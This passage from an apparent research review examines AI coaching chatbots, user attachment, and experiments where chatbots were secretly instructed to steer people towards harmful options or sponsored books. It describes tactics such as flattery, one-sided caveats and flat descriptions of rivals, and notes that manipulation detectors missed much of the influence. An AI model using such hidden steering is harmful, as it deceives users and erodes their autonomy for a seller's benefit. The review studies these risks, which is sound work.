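These results may differ because some choices require more money or effort than others. A tone of voice can easily sway a choice between two similar products when the buyer has little reason to prefer either. Donating takes money, and changing a diet takes weeks of effort. If so, emotional appeals from a coach would be more useful for steering a user from one sleep course to another than for persuading someone to buy a course they did not want. The experiments were not designed to test this explanation.

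### The dispute over attachment

A person who loves a companion chatbot might accept advice from it that they would question from a stranger. Researchers disagree about whether people form such bonds with chatbots. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, which used the strict definition from attachment theory, the study of bonds between children and their carers and similar bonds in adults. People who are attached to someone want to stay close to them, turn to them when distressed, draw on them for the confidence to explore the world, and suffer when separated from them. By this definition, liking a chatbot or using it every day is not enough to count as attachment.

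The reviewers examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that they do not demonstrate attachment in this sense, or a distinct behavioural addiction. People do find these connections meaningful. In one of the studies, 90 per cent of student users of Replika reported loneliness, and 90 per cent also felt moderate to high social support from the app. The team's original search records no longer exist, and the reviewers don't claim to have found every relevant study. Some users may still be attached, since the review concluded only that earlier research has not proved it.

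Julian De Freitas, who led the research on farewells, thinks attachment theory does fit. In a 2026 working paper described by the HBS AI Institute, he argues that relationships with AI companions draw on the same psychological systems that govern how people give and receive care. His evidence includes the behaviour of users who felt they had lost a companion. His team analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two updates (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, and in August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users found colder than GPT-4o. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 per cent on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts expressing such a loss, 20 per cent on the Replika forum and 15 per cent on the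 ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health.

These posts are fairly good evidence of distress at separation but weaker evidence of the other three marks of attachment. People also complain when a company removes other features they like. De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users are not typical and that the analysis counted words without assessing anyone clinically. He thinks attachment to an AI can make people feel secure and isn't harmful in itself, but he worries that it leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next.

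*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) compares conversations with chatbots to research on close human relationships and finds a partial match. People and chatbots can influence each other and talk often about many subjects, and users may feel supported. A chatbot can therefore influence a user even if their bond doesn't qualify as attachment.

The evidence on addiction is similarly mixed. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who escape into role-play from those who treat a chatbot as a companion and those who can't stop asking it questions. According to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the habit affects some users' daily lives, and chatbot design may be partly to blame. The review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence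 chatbots* says the grief and anger after Replika's change resembled withdrawal, but not in a clinically diagnosable form. By the stricter standard in Dolan's report, heavy use becomes a problem only when people lose control of it, let it crowd out the rest of their lives, or continue despite real harm.

The farewell experiments show that a chatbot can keep people chatting longer without a deep bond, since five minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot was enough. Attachment might still matter for some users. In another study that Dolan describes, people who worry about rejection in their human relationships reported more problematic chatbot use, particularly if they tended to see the AI as human-like. This correlation can't show whether the chatbot caused the trouble or whether people already in difficulty turned to it for comfort.

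## Do people act on an AI's personal advice without checking it?

People who want to improve themselves may accept advice they would question in another setting, even from a chatbot they feel no attachment to. The tired mother has asked her coach to change her, so she may see out-of-character advice as the service she signed up for. She also expects change to be uncomfortable, so if she feels uneasy about paying for a course, the coach can tell her that unease is part of growing, and she may then ignore her doubts. If the coach writes its advice in the voice of her calmer self, turning it down may feel like giving up on becoming that person.

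It is a hypothesis that people act on an AI's personal advice without checking it. They may instead examine advice about their own lives more closely than arguments about an imaginary flood barrier, because many have already tried methods that failed and they know things about themselves that the AI coach does not.

A person may follow an AI's advice because they thought it over and found it sensible, so following it does not show that they failed to check it.

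### Acting on advice weeks later

The largest study of what people do with a chatbot's personal advice is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches the risks of AI. In July 2025 the researchers recruited 2,302 British adults, who each chose to answer questions about their health, career or relationships. Most then discussed a problem in that area with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly varied whether the model had instructions that stressed safety, instructions to suggest concrete steps, and personal information about the user. A control group talked to it about hobbies instead. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent returned and reported whether they had followed the advice.

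Of the participants who discussed a personal problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of those who talked about hobbies. This difference doesn't show that people are less critical of personal advice. The chatbot gave advice less often in the hobby conversations, in about four out of ten replies, so there was less to follow. People with a problem also had more reason to act. All the figures rely on participants' own reports, which may be too high if people misremembered or wanted to please the researchers.

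More than 60 per cent of people reported following high-stakes advice from an AI, and the rate did not clearly fall as the stakes rose. A language model graded the stakes by how consequential the main piece of advice in each conversation was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. The rate varied somewhat with the seriousness of the problem, and was highest for moderately serious problems and lowest, at 62 per cent, for very serious ones. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users do not adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences.

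That conclusion is a little strong. The estimate suggested that people followed advice less when the stakes were higher, and its interval only just included zero. Few conversations involved very high stakes, and the researchers couldn't ethically assign people to receive riskier advice. They also don't report whether people checked the advice, so someone who asked a doctor before changing their diet would count the same as someone who changed it without checking.

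The advice was mostly safe, too. A second model screened every reply and replaced those that looked harmful. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. Other evidence suggests chatbots can give good advice on self-improvement. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked teachers, fitness coaches and others with experience of giving advice to judge replies to people struggling with self-discipline. The judges, who didn't know who had written each reply, ranked those from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular answers on Reddit. If the advice is usually good, following it is often reasonable, and a high rate of following it doesn't show how people would respond to bad advice.

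Giving the chatbot personal information, including demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem, raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The interval around this difference runs from almost zero to 8 percentage points. The information did not make the chatbot give more advice, so Luettgau and colleagues think it made the advice more relevant and easier to carry out. They suggest that a commercial assistant with months of memory might have a larger effect, but they did not test one.

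In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, personalisation did not make people more willing to follow advice or significantly more likely to copy impossible suggestions. But a trial with some 330 people per group could easily miss an increase of 4 points, which is equivalent to a d of about 0.1. The results may also differ because Akbulut and colleagues asked people what they intended to do, while Luettgau and colleagues asked what they had done.

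Younger participants, religious believers and experienced chatbot users followed advice more readily than others. Similarly, in the flood-barrier experiment, people more familiar with AI terms were more likely to end up on the assistant's side. Familiarity with chatbots may therefore protect people less than one might hope. People were also more likely to follow advice they found surprising. In an exploratory analysis, they followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them more, although a broader measure of sycophancy showed no clear link. These are correlations, and users who seek praise may differ in other ways from those who do not.

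Following the advice brought no measurable benefit over chatting about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group. By the follow-up this difference had disappeared, and the interval around the estimate was narrow. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than those who didn't, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. Advice based on personal information helped slightly more than unpersonalised advice, but still left people no better off than the hobby group. Between 6 and 8 per cent of participants in each group showed a marked worsening of depression or anxiety symptoms, with no clear difference between groups.

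People in this trial acted on advice from a conversation that left them feeling slightly worse than a chat about hobbies would have. This is only weak evidence that users accept discomfort as part of getting better, because the researchers didn't test whether the discomfort affected what people accepted.

### How bad do the reasons have to be?

People do reject some advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, asked participants about everyday moral choices. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that an online buyer would pay $300. Participants marked what the person should do on a scale from −50 (the selfish choice) to 50 (the altruistic choice), and later answered again after a chatbot had recommended the selfish choice.

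In this experiment with 663 people, the researchers varied the reasons given for the recommendation. One group read plausible arguments, for example that the extra money could pay for education and that the uncle would understand. A second group read the recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral description of the situation. A third read that laptops can become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

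The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from the recommended choice, but the researchers had not predicted this, so the result needs replicating. The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish choice, and adding good reasons made no significant difference. *Justification optional* similarly found, in an experiment with 1,269 people, that they accepted moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons. This was true whether they thought the advice came from a chatbot or a human moral adviser, so people may not be especially deferential to AI.

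In an earlier experiment by Landes and colleagues with 490 people, giving useless advice did not significantly reduce a chatbot's later influence. Half the participants first received useless advice on problems of their own choosing. One person asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, and the chatbot recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this chatbot much lower for quality and trustworthiness than one that had been helpful throughout, but the researchers found no significant difference in influence when the two later gave plausible advice about a moral choice.

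Landes and colleagues suggest that people check whether each piece of advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it. That check would catch the squirrel example but probably not a covert advertisement, because a seller can easily give a plausible reason. The tired mother would notice if her coach told her that mattresses have feelings, but she would have less reason to question "An evening course would suit you", even if the coach gave no argument for it.

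These experiments involved small decisions by imaginary people, and participants lost nothing by agreeing. People might want better reasons before following advice about their own lives, such as advice to break a promise to an uncle.

The results also suggest that advice from a "better self", which appeals to people's ideals, may not be especially hard to resist. In the experiment on the chatbot's record, selfish advice changed people's answers by 22 points on average and altruistic advice by 15. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) found that people followed AI-written advice that encouraged dishonesty but not advice that encouraged honesty. However, participants in the laptop experiment leaned towards altruism before they saw any advice, and a similar lean would have left less room for altruistic advice to change people's answers. The participants also hadn't asked for help in becoming more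 generous, whereas the mother did ask for help in becoming calmer.

### When users correct an AI's picture of them

An AI coach that works with people's goals also makes claims about who they are, which users can compare with what they know about themselves. To study how people respond, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026, *Rewriting the Self*) asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each story in the first person with a more constructive outlook.

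Negative feelings fell by an average of 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much of this came from the rewriting. Participants rated the new version 0.6 points closer to the person they wanted to be, but 1.3 points further from the person they were. Their sense that the text was their own fell by 1.9 points.

The first-person wording made some people more receptive, as the hypothesis predicts. One said the suggestions felt as if they were "really coming from me", and another felt less judged than by a therapist. But it made others wary, especially when the text included plans made on their behalf. "Why are you trying to be me?" one participant asked. Another did not feel confident enough to say that they would "commit" to embracing their identity, but was open to suggestions from a different voice "as long as it doesn't pretend to be me".

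An ideal self could also cause stress. One participant couldn't visit his family because of his visa status, and in the rewritten story he said he could find ways to stay connected. He dismissed this as "empty talk" and said the text made him feel inadequate because it called for steps he couldn't take. Another said the excessive positivity made their "dark side seem even darker". Yang and colleagues suggest that an ideal within reach can motivate people, while a distant one makes them more aware of the gap. An AI coach that has the mother say "I wake up rested and patient" might only remind her that she doesn't. A seller could also use that feeling, as in the third reply to her bad night.

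*InnerPond* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gave users more control over how the AI described them. Its 17 South Korean participants were each choosing between two careers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used a survey of each person's personality, values, strengths and weaknesses to write roughly ten "inner voices" for them, with names such as "Myself, Seeking Stability". Users could edit, delete and talk to these voices, and add their own.

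Nine participants kept every voice, and the others removed only one or two. Their corrections were often precise. One deleted a voice anxious about success, saying, "This is not me." Another said a voice "longing" for the prestige of a professorship exaggerated a milder wish. A third changed "economic stability" to "economic abundance". Twelve people added voices they thought were missing.

The low number of deletions may mean that the voices were accurate, since they drew on what people had said about themselves. But people also tend to accept vague descriptions of their character as true, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. Adding an invented trait to each person's pond would help separate these explanations, because anyone checking carefully should remove it.

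Some participants accepted descriptions of themselves that they had at first rejected. One man denied that a voice called "Myself, Lacking Expertise" had anything to do with him. After talking to it, he decided that he might have been carrying an anxiety he had never had time to notice. The study can't show whether he learned something true about himself or the chatbot talked him into an insecurity. The difference matters if the company behind the chatbot also sells training courses. Jeon and colleagues warn that users may accept unfamiliar accounts of themselves without enough reflection, and that adolescents and people with mental health problems may be particularly susceptible.

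Both studies encouraged scrutiny because researchers watched participants work and asked them to explain what they had changed. Someone reading a coach's message alone is in a very different situation. Participants did notice when a text contradicted their feelings or made decisions for them, but people may be less likely to notice a hidden aim in a message that, like a skilled seller's pitch, mostly repeats what they already believe about themselves.

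### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here tested whether a goal-based or emotional AI intervention leaves people more open to marketing or manipulation afterwards. Fang and colleagues warned of this danger when they built their cloned-voice system, but they didn't measure it. The chatbot in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues was not used to sell anything.

A good test would randomly assign people who want to sleep better to one of three AI coaches for four weeks. All three would give the same sleep advice for the same amount of time each day, but one would use people's goals and ideal selves, another would respond to their moods, and the third would do neither.

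A week after the coaching ended, each participant would receive $20 to spend or keep and would talk to a shopping assistant that seemed unrelated to the coach. For half of each group, the assistant would honestly recommend a good sleep course. For the other half, it would have hidden instructions to promote a worse course at the same price. Participants could open an independent comparison of the courses with one click. The researchers would record who bought the recommended course and who checked the comparison first. Afterwards, they would explain the deception and refund anyone who had bought the worse course.

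The honest recommendation is needed to interpret the results. Suppose 20 per cent of people with the plain coach buy the worse course, compared with 30 per cent of those with the goal-based coach. If purchases of the good course also rise, from 50 per cent with the plain coach to 60 per cent with the goal-based coach, the goal-based coaching may only have made people keener on sleep courses. But if 50 per cent of both groups buy the good course, the goal-based coaching has made people worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones, as the hypothesis predicts.

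The researchers would need about 700 people in each of the six subgroups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that second pattern. The total, about 4,200, is nearly twice as many as Luettgau and colleagues recruited. With more money, they could add a version in which the coach recommends the course. If people resisted the unfamiliar assistant but bought from the coach, the danger would be their trust in that coach rather than a general loss of judgement.

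## How far can a chatbot with a hidden aim steer beliefs and purchases?

None of the studies so far combined coaching with a hidden sales pitch, but three randomised experiments tested the effect of a hidden aim by itself. In each, researchers secretly instructed some chatbots to steer people and compared them with chatbots that had no such instructions, a comparison missing from the flood-barrier experiment.

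### Moving people to a worse choice

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed the decisions of 233 Chinese- and English-speaking adults. About half had to choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The others had to choose how to respond to low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful product might look like a scam, cost more than the budget allowed, or seem cheap but require a subscription. The harmful responses to the emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

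Participants rated all four options out of 10, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated them again. The option a person rated highest counted as their choice. There were three versions of the chatbot. The neutral one tried to help. The manipulative one had hidden instructions to steer people towards one of the harmful options. The third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery, guilt trips and false urgency. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed in each direction.

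| | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: moved to a harmful option | 28.3 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
| Shopping: moved to the good option | 31.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Emotional: moved to the good option | 28.2 | 11.7 | 13.0 |

These figures come from the detailed results. The paper's abstract gives slightly different ones for shopping, including 35.8 per cent for the neutral chatbot.

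The hidden aim increased harmful moves by about 33 percentage points in shopping and 29 in the emotional problems. The researchers also counted a switch from one harmful option to another as a harmful move, so some of these people had not given up a good choice. After talking to the manipulative chatbot, people favoured a harmful option in about 85 per cent of shopping decisions, compared with 52 per cent after the neutral one. For the emotional problems, the figures were 63 and 34 per cent. The 52 per cent figure for the neutral chatbot suggests that the products, which had no brand names, were hard to tell apart.

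Sabour and colleagues' trial gives little reason to think that people resist manipulation better when the subject is emotional rather than financial. The manipulative chatbot led to more harmful moves than the neutral one, by about the same margin in both areas. The researchers conclude that people are more susceptible to manipulation in financial matters because harmful moves were more common there overall, but this was also true with the neutral chatbot.

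In the shopping decisions, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful moves. This link would be useful to a seller of self-improvement courses, but it may well be due to chance. The researchers tested more than two dozen traits and circumstances in each area, and only two reached statistical significance, about as many as chance would produce.

Participants were deciding for an imaginary user whose needs and budget the researchers had made up, so a bad subscription would have cost them nothing. People may be more careful with their own money. But the researchers also excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental illness, and some of those people might have been easier to steer.

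### Changing beliefs about everyday problems

People's beliefs about their own lives should be harder to shift than their preferences between unfamiliar fitness trackers. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on such beliefs with 1,035 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers based the experiment on PUPPET, their classification of the ways chatbots can manipulate people emotionally. Participants picked an everyday question about work or study, money, privacy, health or relationships. They rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the statement again.

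The researchers gave some chatbots a harmful hidden aim. These chatbots tried to make the user dependent on them, put productivity above wellbeing, extract personal data, encourage spending or promote a worldview. Others had prosocial versions of these aims, such as pointing the user to friends or to cheaper products. Both kinds used tactics from a list that included fear, flattery and appeals to authority. Two control groups talked to a chatbot with no hidden aim.

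Half of the chatbots in each category also had a profile of the user. It covered personality, moral values, hobbies and how much the user valued goals such as wealth, health and personal growth. The table shows the average belief shift in points out of 100.

| Hidden aim | Generic chatbot | Personalised chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Prosocial | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| None | 3.5 | −0.5 |

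Chatbots with a harmful aim moved people about 10 points in the intended direction, 8 or 9 points more than in the control groups. The effect size is about d = 0.4, between small and medium. The paper's main comparison pools the harmful and prosocial aims, which lowers the average shift to 5.8 points and the effect to d = 0.20.

Shen and colleagues treat the negative figures for prosocial aims as slight movement away from the chatbot's aim. But their pooled average of 5.8 is only possible if those groups moved slightly towards it, so the signs of those figures may be reversed. Either way, the prosocial aims had little effect.

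The researchers suggest that people already agreed with much of what the prosocial chatbots said, so this does not mean that bad advice is inherently more convincing than good advice. Someone who rates "I need rest as well as work" at 90 out of 100 can raise that rating by only 10 points, while someone who doubts that a chatbot can replace friends has much more room to change their mind.

The averages also hide a lot of variation. Ratings changed by about 16 points on average, up or down, and they varied about as much in the control groups as in the others. Much of the change in any one person's ratings therefore had nothing to do with the hidden aim. These results also can't show how well the chatbot sold things, because they combine all five kinds of aim.

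The team repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 new participants, and found changes of a similar overall size. This is weak evidence that the hidden aim works equally well with another model, because each of the six chatbot versions had only about 19 users and the comparison counted movement in any direction.

### What happens to a thousand shoppers?

The experiment by Salvi and colleagues at Princeton comes closest to a real sale. In early 2026 they asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of nearly 5,500 Kindle titles that averaged $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers' software randomly chose one in five of the books shown to participants and secretly marked them as sponsored.

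The shop had five versions, each used by about 400 people. The first was an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. In the second, a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described all books in the catalogue's neutral words. In the other three, the chatbot tried to persuade people to choose a sponsored book. The third version didn't disclose this. The fourth warned people that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled those books "Sponsored". In the fifth, the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent.

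Unlike in ChatGPT's advertising, as OpenAI describes it, the same chatbot gave the advice and did the selling.

If people had chosen at random, about 20 per cent would have picked a sponsored book. With the search page, 22.4 per cent picked one, compared with 26.8 per cent with the neutral chatbot, a difference that chance could explain. Persuasion by the chatbot raised the share to 61.2 per cent. The share was 55.5 per cent with the warning and labels, and 40.7 per cent when the chatbot hid its intent. The next table gives these and the study's other main results per 1,000 shoppers.

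| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Kept their book instead of taking $1 | Kept it after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 224 | 117 | 331 | 318 |
| Neutral chatbot | 268 | 107 | 303 | 270 |
| Persuasive chatbot | 612 | 223 | 376 | 324 |
| Persuasive, with warning and labels | 555 | 399 | 388 | 338 |
| Persuasive, hiding its intent | 407 | 146 | 382 | 330 |

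The neutral chatbot is the best comparison, because it differs from the persuasive ones only in how it talks about the books. Out of 1,000 shoppers, open persuasion led 344 more to choose a sponsored book, but only 116 more to report any bias. A company that told its chatbot to hide its intent would gain 139 extra choices instead of 344, a loss of about 60 per cent. That may matter to a company that cares more about this month's sales than about its reputation.

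People made 57 fewer sponsored choices per 1,000 when the persuasion came with a warning and labels than when the same persuasion was undisclosed (confidence interval: 152 fewer to 38 more). Disclosure may have helped somewhat, but it clearly left most of the influence in place. The researchers ran the labelled and concealed versions about two weeks after the other three, so this comparison was not randomised.

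The team divided the chatbot users among five models from different companies: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. How often people chose sponsored books did not differ significantly between models. With only about 80 people per model in each version, the team could have missed moderate differences, but the ability to sell in this way is clearly not limited to one company's model.

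### Did people notice?

In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, most people found the manipulative chatbots helpful. For the shopping decisions, 87 per cent rated the manipulative chatbot helpful, compared with 79 per cent for the one with the list of tactics and 97.5 per cent for the neutral one. In their general comments, 13 and 29 per cent of users of the two manipulative versions mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, while no users of the neutral chatbot did. For the emotional problems, the shares were 8 and 10 per cent, against about 3 per cent for the neutral version. Nobody asked participants directly about ulterior motives, so more of them may have been suspicious.

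The Princeton team asked shoppers whether they had noticed any bias, and those who had then named the books they thought the system favoured. The researchers scored each person by the share of those books that were sponsored, and gave zero to anyone who had noticed no bias. The average score was 2.9 per cent with the search page, 3.6 per cent with the neutral chatbot, 17.9 per cent with open persuasion, 35.1 per cent with the warning and labels, and 9.5 per cent when the chatbot hid its intent.

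These scores were low mainly because so few people suspected anything. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6 per cent reported bias, not significantly more than the 10.7 per cent who reported it in the neutral chatbot. Among those who noticed bias in the unlabelled persuasive chatbot, average accuracy was 80 per cent. This fits the theory of persuasion knowledge, since those who suspected a sales pitch could usually tell what the chatbot was selling.

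The result for the labelled version is harder to interpret. Only about 40 per cent of that group said they had noticed bias, although they had read a warning and seen labels throughout. Some may not have understood the labels, while others may have seen them but not thought of an open promotion as bias.

### Running down the alternatives

All three experiments suggest that safeguards designed to detect manipulative tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency, would miss much of the chatbots' influence.

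Sabour and colleagues found that the list of tactics gave the chatbot no detectable advantage. In shopping, the version without the list produced 1.8 percentage points more harmful moves, but the trial was too small to rule out a difference of about 10 points in either direction. The researchers conclude that a hidden objective is enough to steer people. This slightly overstates the result, because even the version without the list had instructions to consider the person's vulnerabilities before replying, so it was more than an ordinary assistant with a different goal.

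The chatbot given the list of tactics seldom used the harshest ones. Most often it associated the harmful option with pleasant feelings, which it did in 30 per cent of its shopping messages and 46 per cent of its emotional ones. It also often drew attention away from drawbacks. Guilt trips made up only 2 and 5 per cent of messages, so there was little of the pleading found in companion apps.

Shen and colleagues tried several existing methods for detecting manipulative language on their conversations, but none of the results correlated well with how far people's beliefs moved. A chatbot may flatter a user without convincing them, or change their mind in language that no detector would flag. A company that screened its coaching chatbot's messages for known tactics might therefore feel reassured without learning much about the chatbot's effect on users.

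The team had four language models predict each person's final rating from the conversation. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance. GPT-4o did best, but its predictions accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. The models also saw the starting rating, which may explain some of their accuracy, because a person who starts near 100 can hardly move up. Adding the person's background and personality did not consistently help. According to the paper's abstract, the models underestimated the shifts, but Gemini and Llama overestimated them on average.

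The Princeton team compared what the chatbots wrote about sponsored and unsponsored books. When free to persuade, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books, and gave each one about 67 more words. Outright false claims in favour of a sponsored book were rare, with a gap of only 3 points.

The chatbots also undersold the unsponsored books. They often added caveats and warnings, or gave flat descriptions that offered no reason to read them. These two tactics had the strongest statistical links with shoppers' choices. Conversations in which the chatbot added caveats only to the unsponsored books were about 21 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than otherwise similar conversations in which it treated all books alike. The figure for flat descriptions was 19 points. Praise had no clear link with choices, but nearly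 all the persuasive chatbots used it, so there was little variation to analyse.

These are correlations, because the chatbots chose their own tactics during the conversation. For example, a shopper who sounded doubtful about every book may have prompted the chatbot to add caveats. Random assignment shows that the persuasive instructions worked, but not which tactic was responsible. When the chatbots had to hide their intent, they almost stopped giving the other books flat descriptions, used fewer caveats, and persuaded fewer people, which supports the researchers' account.

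This kind of influence would be hard for a user to spot because each sentence can be true. Suppose the tired mother asks her coach to compare three sleep courses. It gives the company's own course a warm paragraph, calls a free one "a basic introduction", and mentions that some people found the third rather slow. She could check every statement and find nothing false, but the comparison would still mislead her, and she could see that only if she knew what the coach had left out. On Noggle's account this is manipulation because it draws her attention away from what is relevant to her choice.

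### What did personalisation add?

Personalisation may make a dishonest adviser more effective even if it adds little to an honest one. The PUPPET study is the most direct test of this so far. When the chatbots had a harmful aim, the generic one moved people 9.7 points and the personalised one moved them 0.7 points more, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 4 points less to 5 points more. Personalisation is therefore unlikely to add a very large benefit, but the experiment could have missed an effect about 50 per cent larger than the generic chatbot's.

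Two human raters who read a sample of 17 conversations gave the personalised chatbots an average of 3.8 out of 5 for tailoring, against 2.0 for the generic ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that current models already adapt so well to what a user says in the conversation that a profile adds little, but they did not test this explanation.

The design may also have limited what a profile could do. The software picked the available tactics at random, so a chatbot that knew a user was anxious might not have had fear among its options. The profile recorded life goals only as general ratings, such as how much the person valued health, whereas a real coach would know specific goals, such as a mother's wish to stop snapping at her children. The null result is therefore good evidence about profiles built from a standard questionnaire, but weaker evidence about what a chatbot could do with months of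 personal conversations.

The shopping study gives mild evidence of the opposite. The persuasive chatbots had no stored profile of the shopper, but they were 65 percentage points more likely to link a sponsored book than another book to tastes the shopper had mentioned. This was the only promotional tactic clearly associated with the final choice, with a difference of about 12 points. Again, the association may not be causal, because shoppers who talk freely about what they like may also be easier to please. If it is causal, a seller may gain more from knowing what a person wants at that moment than from knowing their neuroticism score.

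The trial by Sabour and colleagues cannot settle the matter, because all three chatbots, including the neutral one, knew the participants' personality scores.

### Would the effects hold in real life?

The results look very different in size. In the PUPPET study, harmful aims shifted beliefs by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, while the persuasive shopping chatbot changed what a third of people chose. One reason may be that beliefs about work or friendship rest on years of experience, while few shoppers strongly prefer one unfamiliar novel to another. The shopping chatbot also controlled nearly everything people knew about the books, and the researchers had asked them not to look up more online. Real shoppers can read reviews, although those who use a chatbot to save time may not.

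The stakes were low in all three experiments. Shoppers were not spending their own money, and they had to pick something. In a pilot, almost everyone gave up their book when researchers offered $2 for it. People who cared so little about the outcome had no reason to resist a friendly recommendation, and they might be much harder to steer when buying a car or a $300 course. But in the British advice trial described earlier, people's readiness to follow a chatbot did not clearly fall as the stakes rose.

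Each experiment also lasted only one session. If a coach recommended its own products every week, users might gradually lose trust in it, or months of good advice on other matters might make them more likely to follow its recommendations. Salvi and colleagues mention both possibilities and can't say which is more likely. Their survey suggests that a pleasant conversation can hide a good deal of steering. People rated their experience with the persuasive chatbot at 4.2 out of 5, the same as with the neutral one and higher than with the search page.

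The experiment also differed from real advertising because the sponsored books were chosen at random. The researchers needed this so that the sponsored books would be as good as the others on average and any difference would come from the promotion. Real advertisers try to reach people who are likely to want the product. Better matching could make persuasion more effective, as the researchers point out, but it could also leave shoppers with books they like more. Shoppers could instead end up with books they like less if the companies most willing to pay for promotion are those whose products would not sell on their merits.

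These objections are good reason not to expect 344 extra sales per 1,000 customers from a real coaching app, but they cast less doubt on whether the effect exists. It appeared in experiments by three teams using different tasks, and the control groups make it unlikely that general enthusiasm for chatbots explains it.

### Is it a harm if the buyer is content?

After choosing a book, each shopper could keep it or take a $1 bonus. About 38 per cent of shoppers who had used the persuasive chatbot kept the book, compared with 33 per cent who had used the search page and 30 per cent who had used the neutral chatbot. None of these differences was statistically significant. If people kept sponsored and unsponsored books equally often, about 230 in every 1,000 shoppers would have kept a sponsored book after open persuasion, compared with 81 after using the neutral chatbot. The company would have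 gained without its customers being any less satisfied.

The researchers then told everyone about the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let them decide again. After learning how the persuasive chatbot had promoted some of the books, 26 of the roughly 152 people in that group who had kept their book (about one in six) took the dollar instead, and 5 others switched from the dollar to the book. In the search page group, 10 of about 133 people who had kept their book switched to the dollar. The drop was almost identical in the group that had seen labels all along, which suggests that the labels had not told people what the later explanation did.

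Salvi and colleagues read the high share of people who stood by their choice as a sign that the chatbot had genuinely convinced them. One could go further and argue that nobody was harmed, and that the chatbot did people a favour, like a friend who talks someone into an unfamiliar novel. The sponsored books were as good as the rest on average, people felt equally confident that their book would suit them, and most still wanted it once they knew the truth.

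But the test was easy to pass. Most people, including 62 per cent of those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot, had already preferred a dollar to their book, so the test applied only to the keener readers. These figures also include everyone who had picked an unsponsored book. Most importantly, shoppers could not swap their book for another. Keeping it showed that they valued it at more than a dollar, but not that they would have chosen it after a fair comparison, since a shopper who had heard that a rival novel was slow may still have believed it.

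El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. The experiment gives fairly good evidence of process harm, since the chatbot changed the choices of about a third of shoppers by describing the books unevenly, and most of them did not notice. Evidence of outcome harm is much weaker, because a person who reads their second-favourite novel has lost very little, if anything. For Susser and colleagues, process harm is objectionable in itself, because it takes away some of people's autonomy. Someone who cares only about outcomes would see little to object to. Even so, the other books' writers would have a complaint, because they lost readers for reasons that had nothing to do with their writing.

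The argument that buyers are content also depends on when they are asked. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) mathematically models a platform that offers products to a user who learns only slowly how good they are. Some products are "glossy", meaning they look better than they are, and AI helps the platform identify them. In this model, AI leaves users better off if the gloss wears off quickly, but worse off if it lasts, because the platform can then profit by showing them glossy products of low quality. A wider choice of products makes this worse because it gives the platform more glossy ones to offer.

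The model is theoretical, but it helps show which purchases the book experiment's results can apply to. A reader usually knows within a few chapters whether a novel is good. The mother who buys a sleep course might need two months to tell whether it works, and she could recommend it to a friend in the meantime. If she still sleeps badly, she may blame her own lack of discipline.

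## Do warnings and labels protect users?

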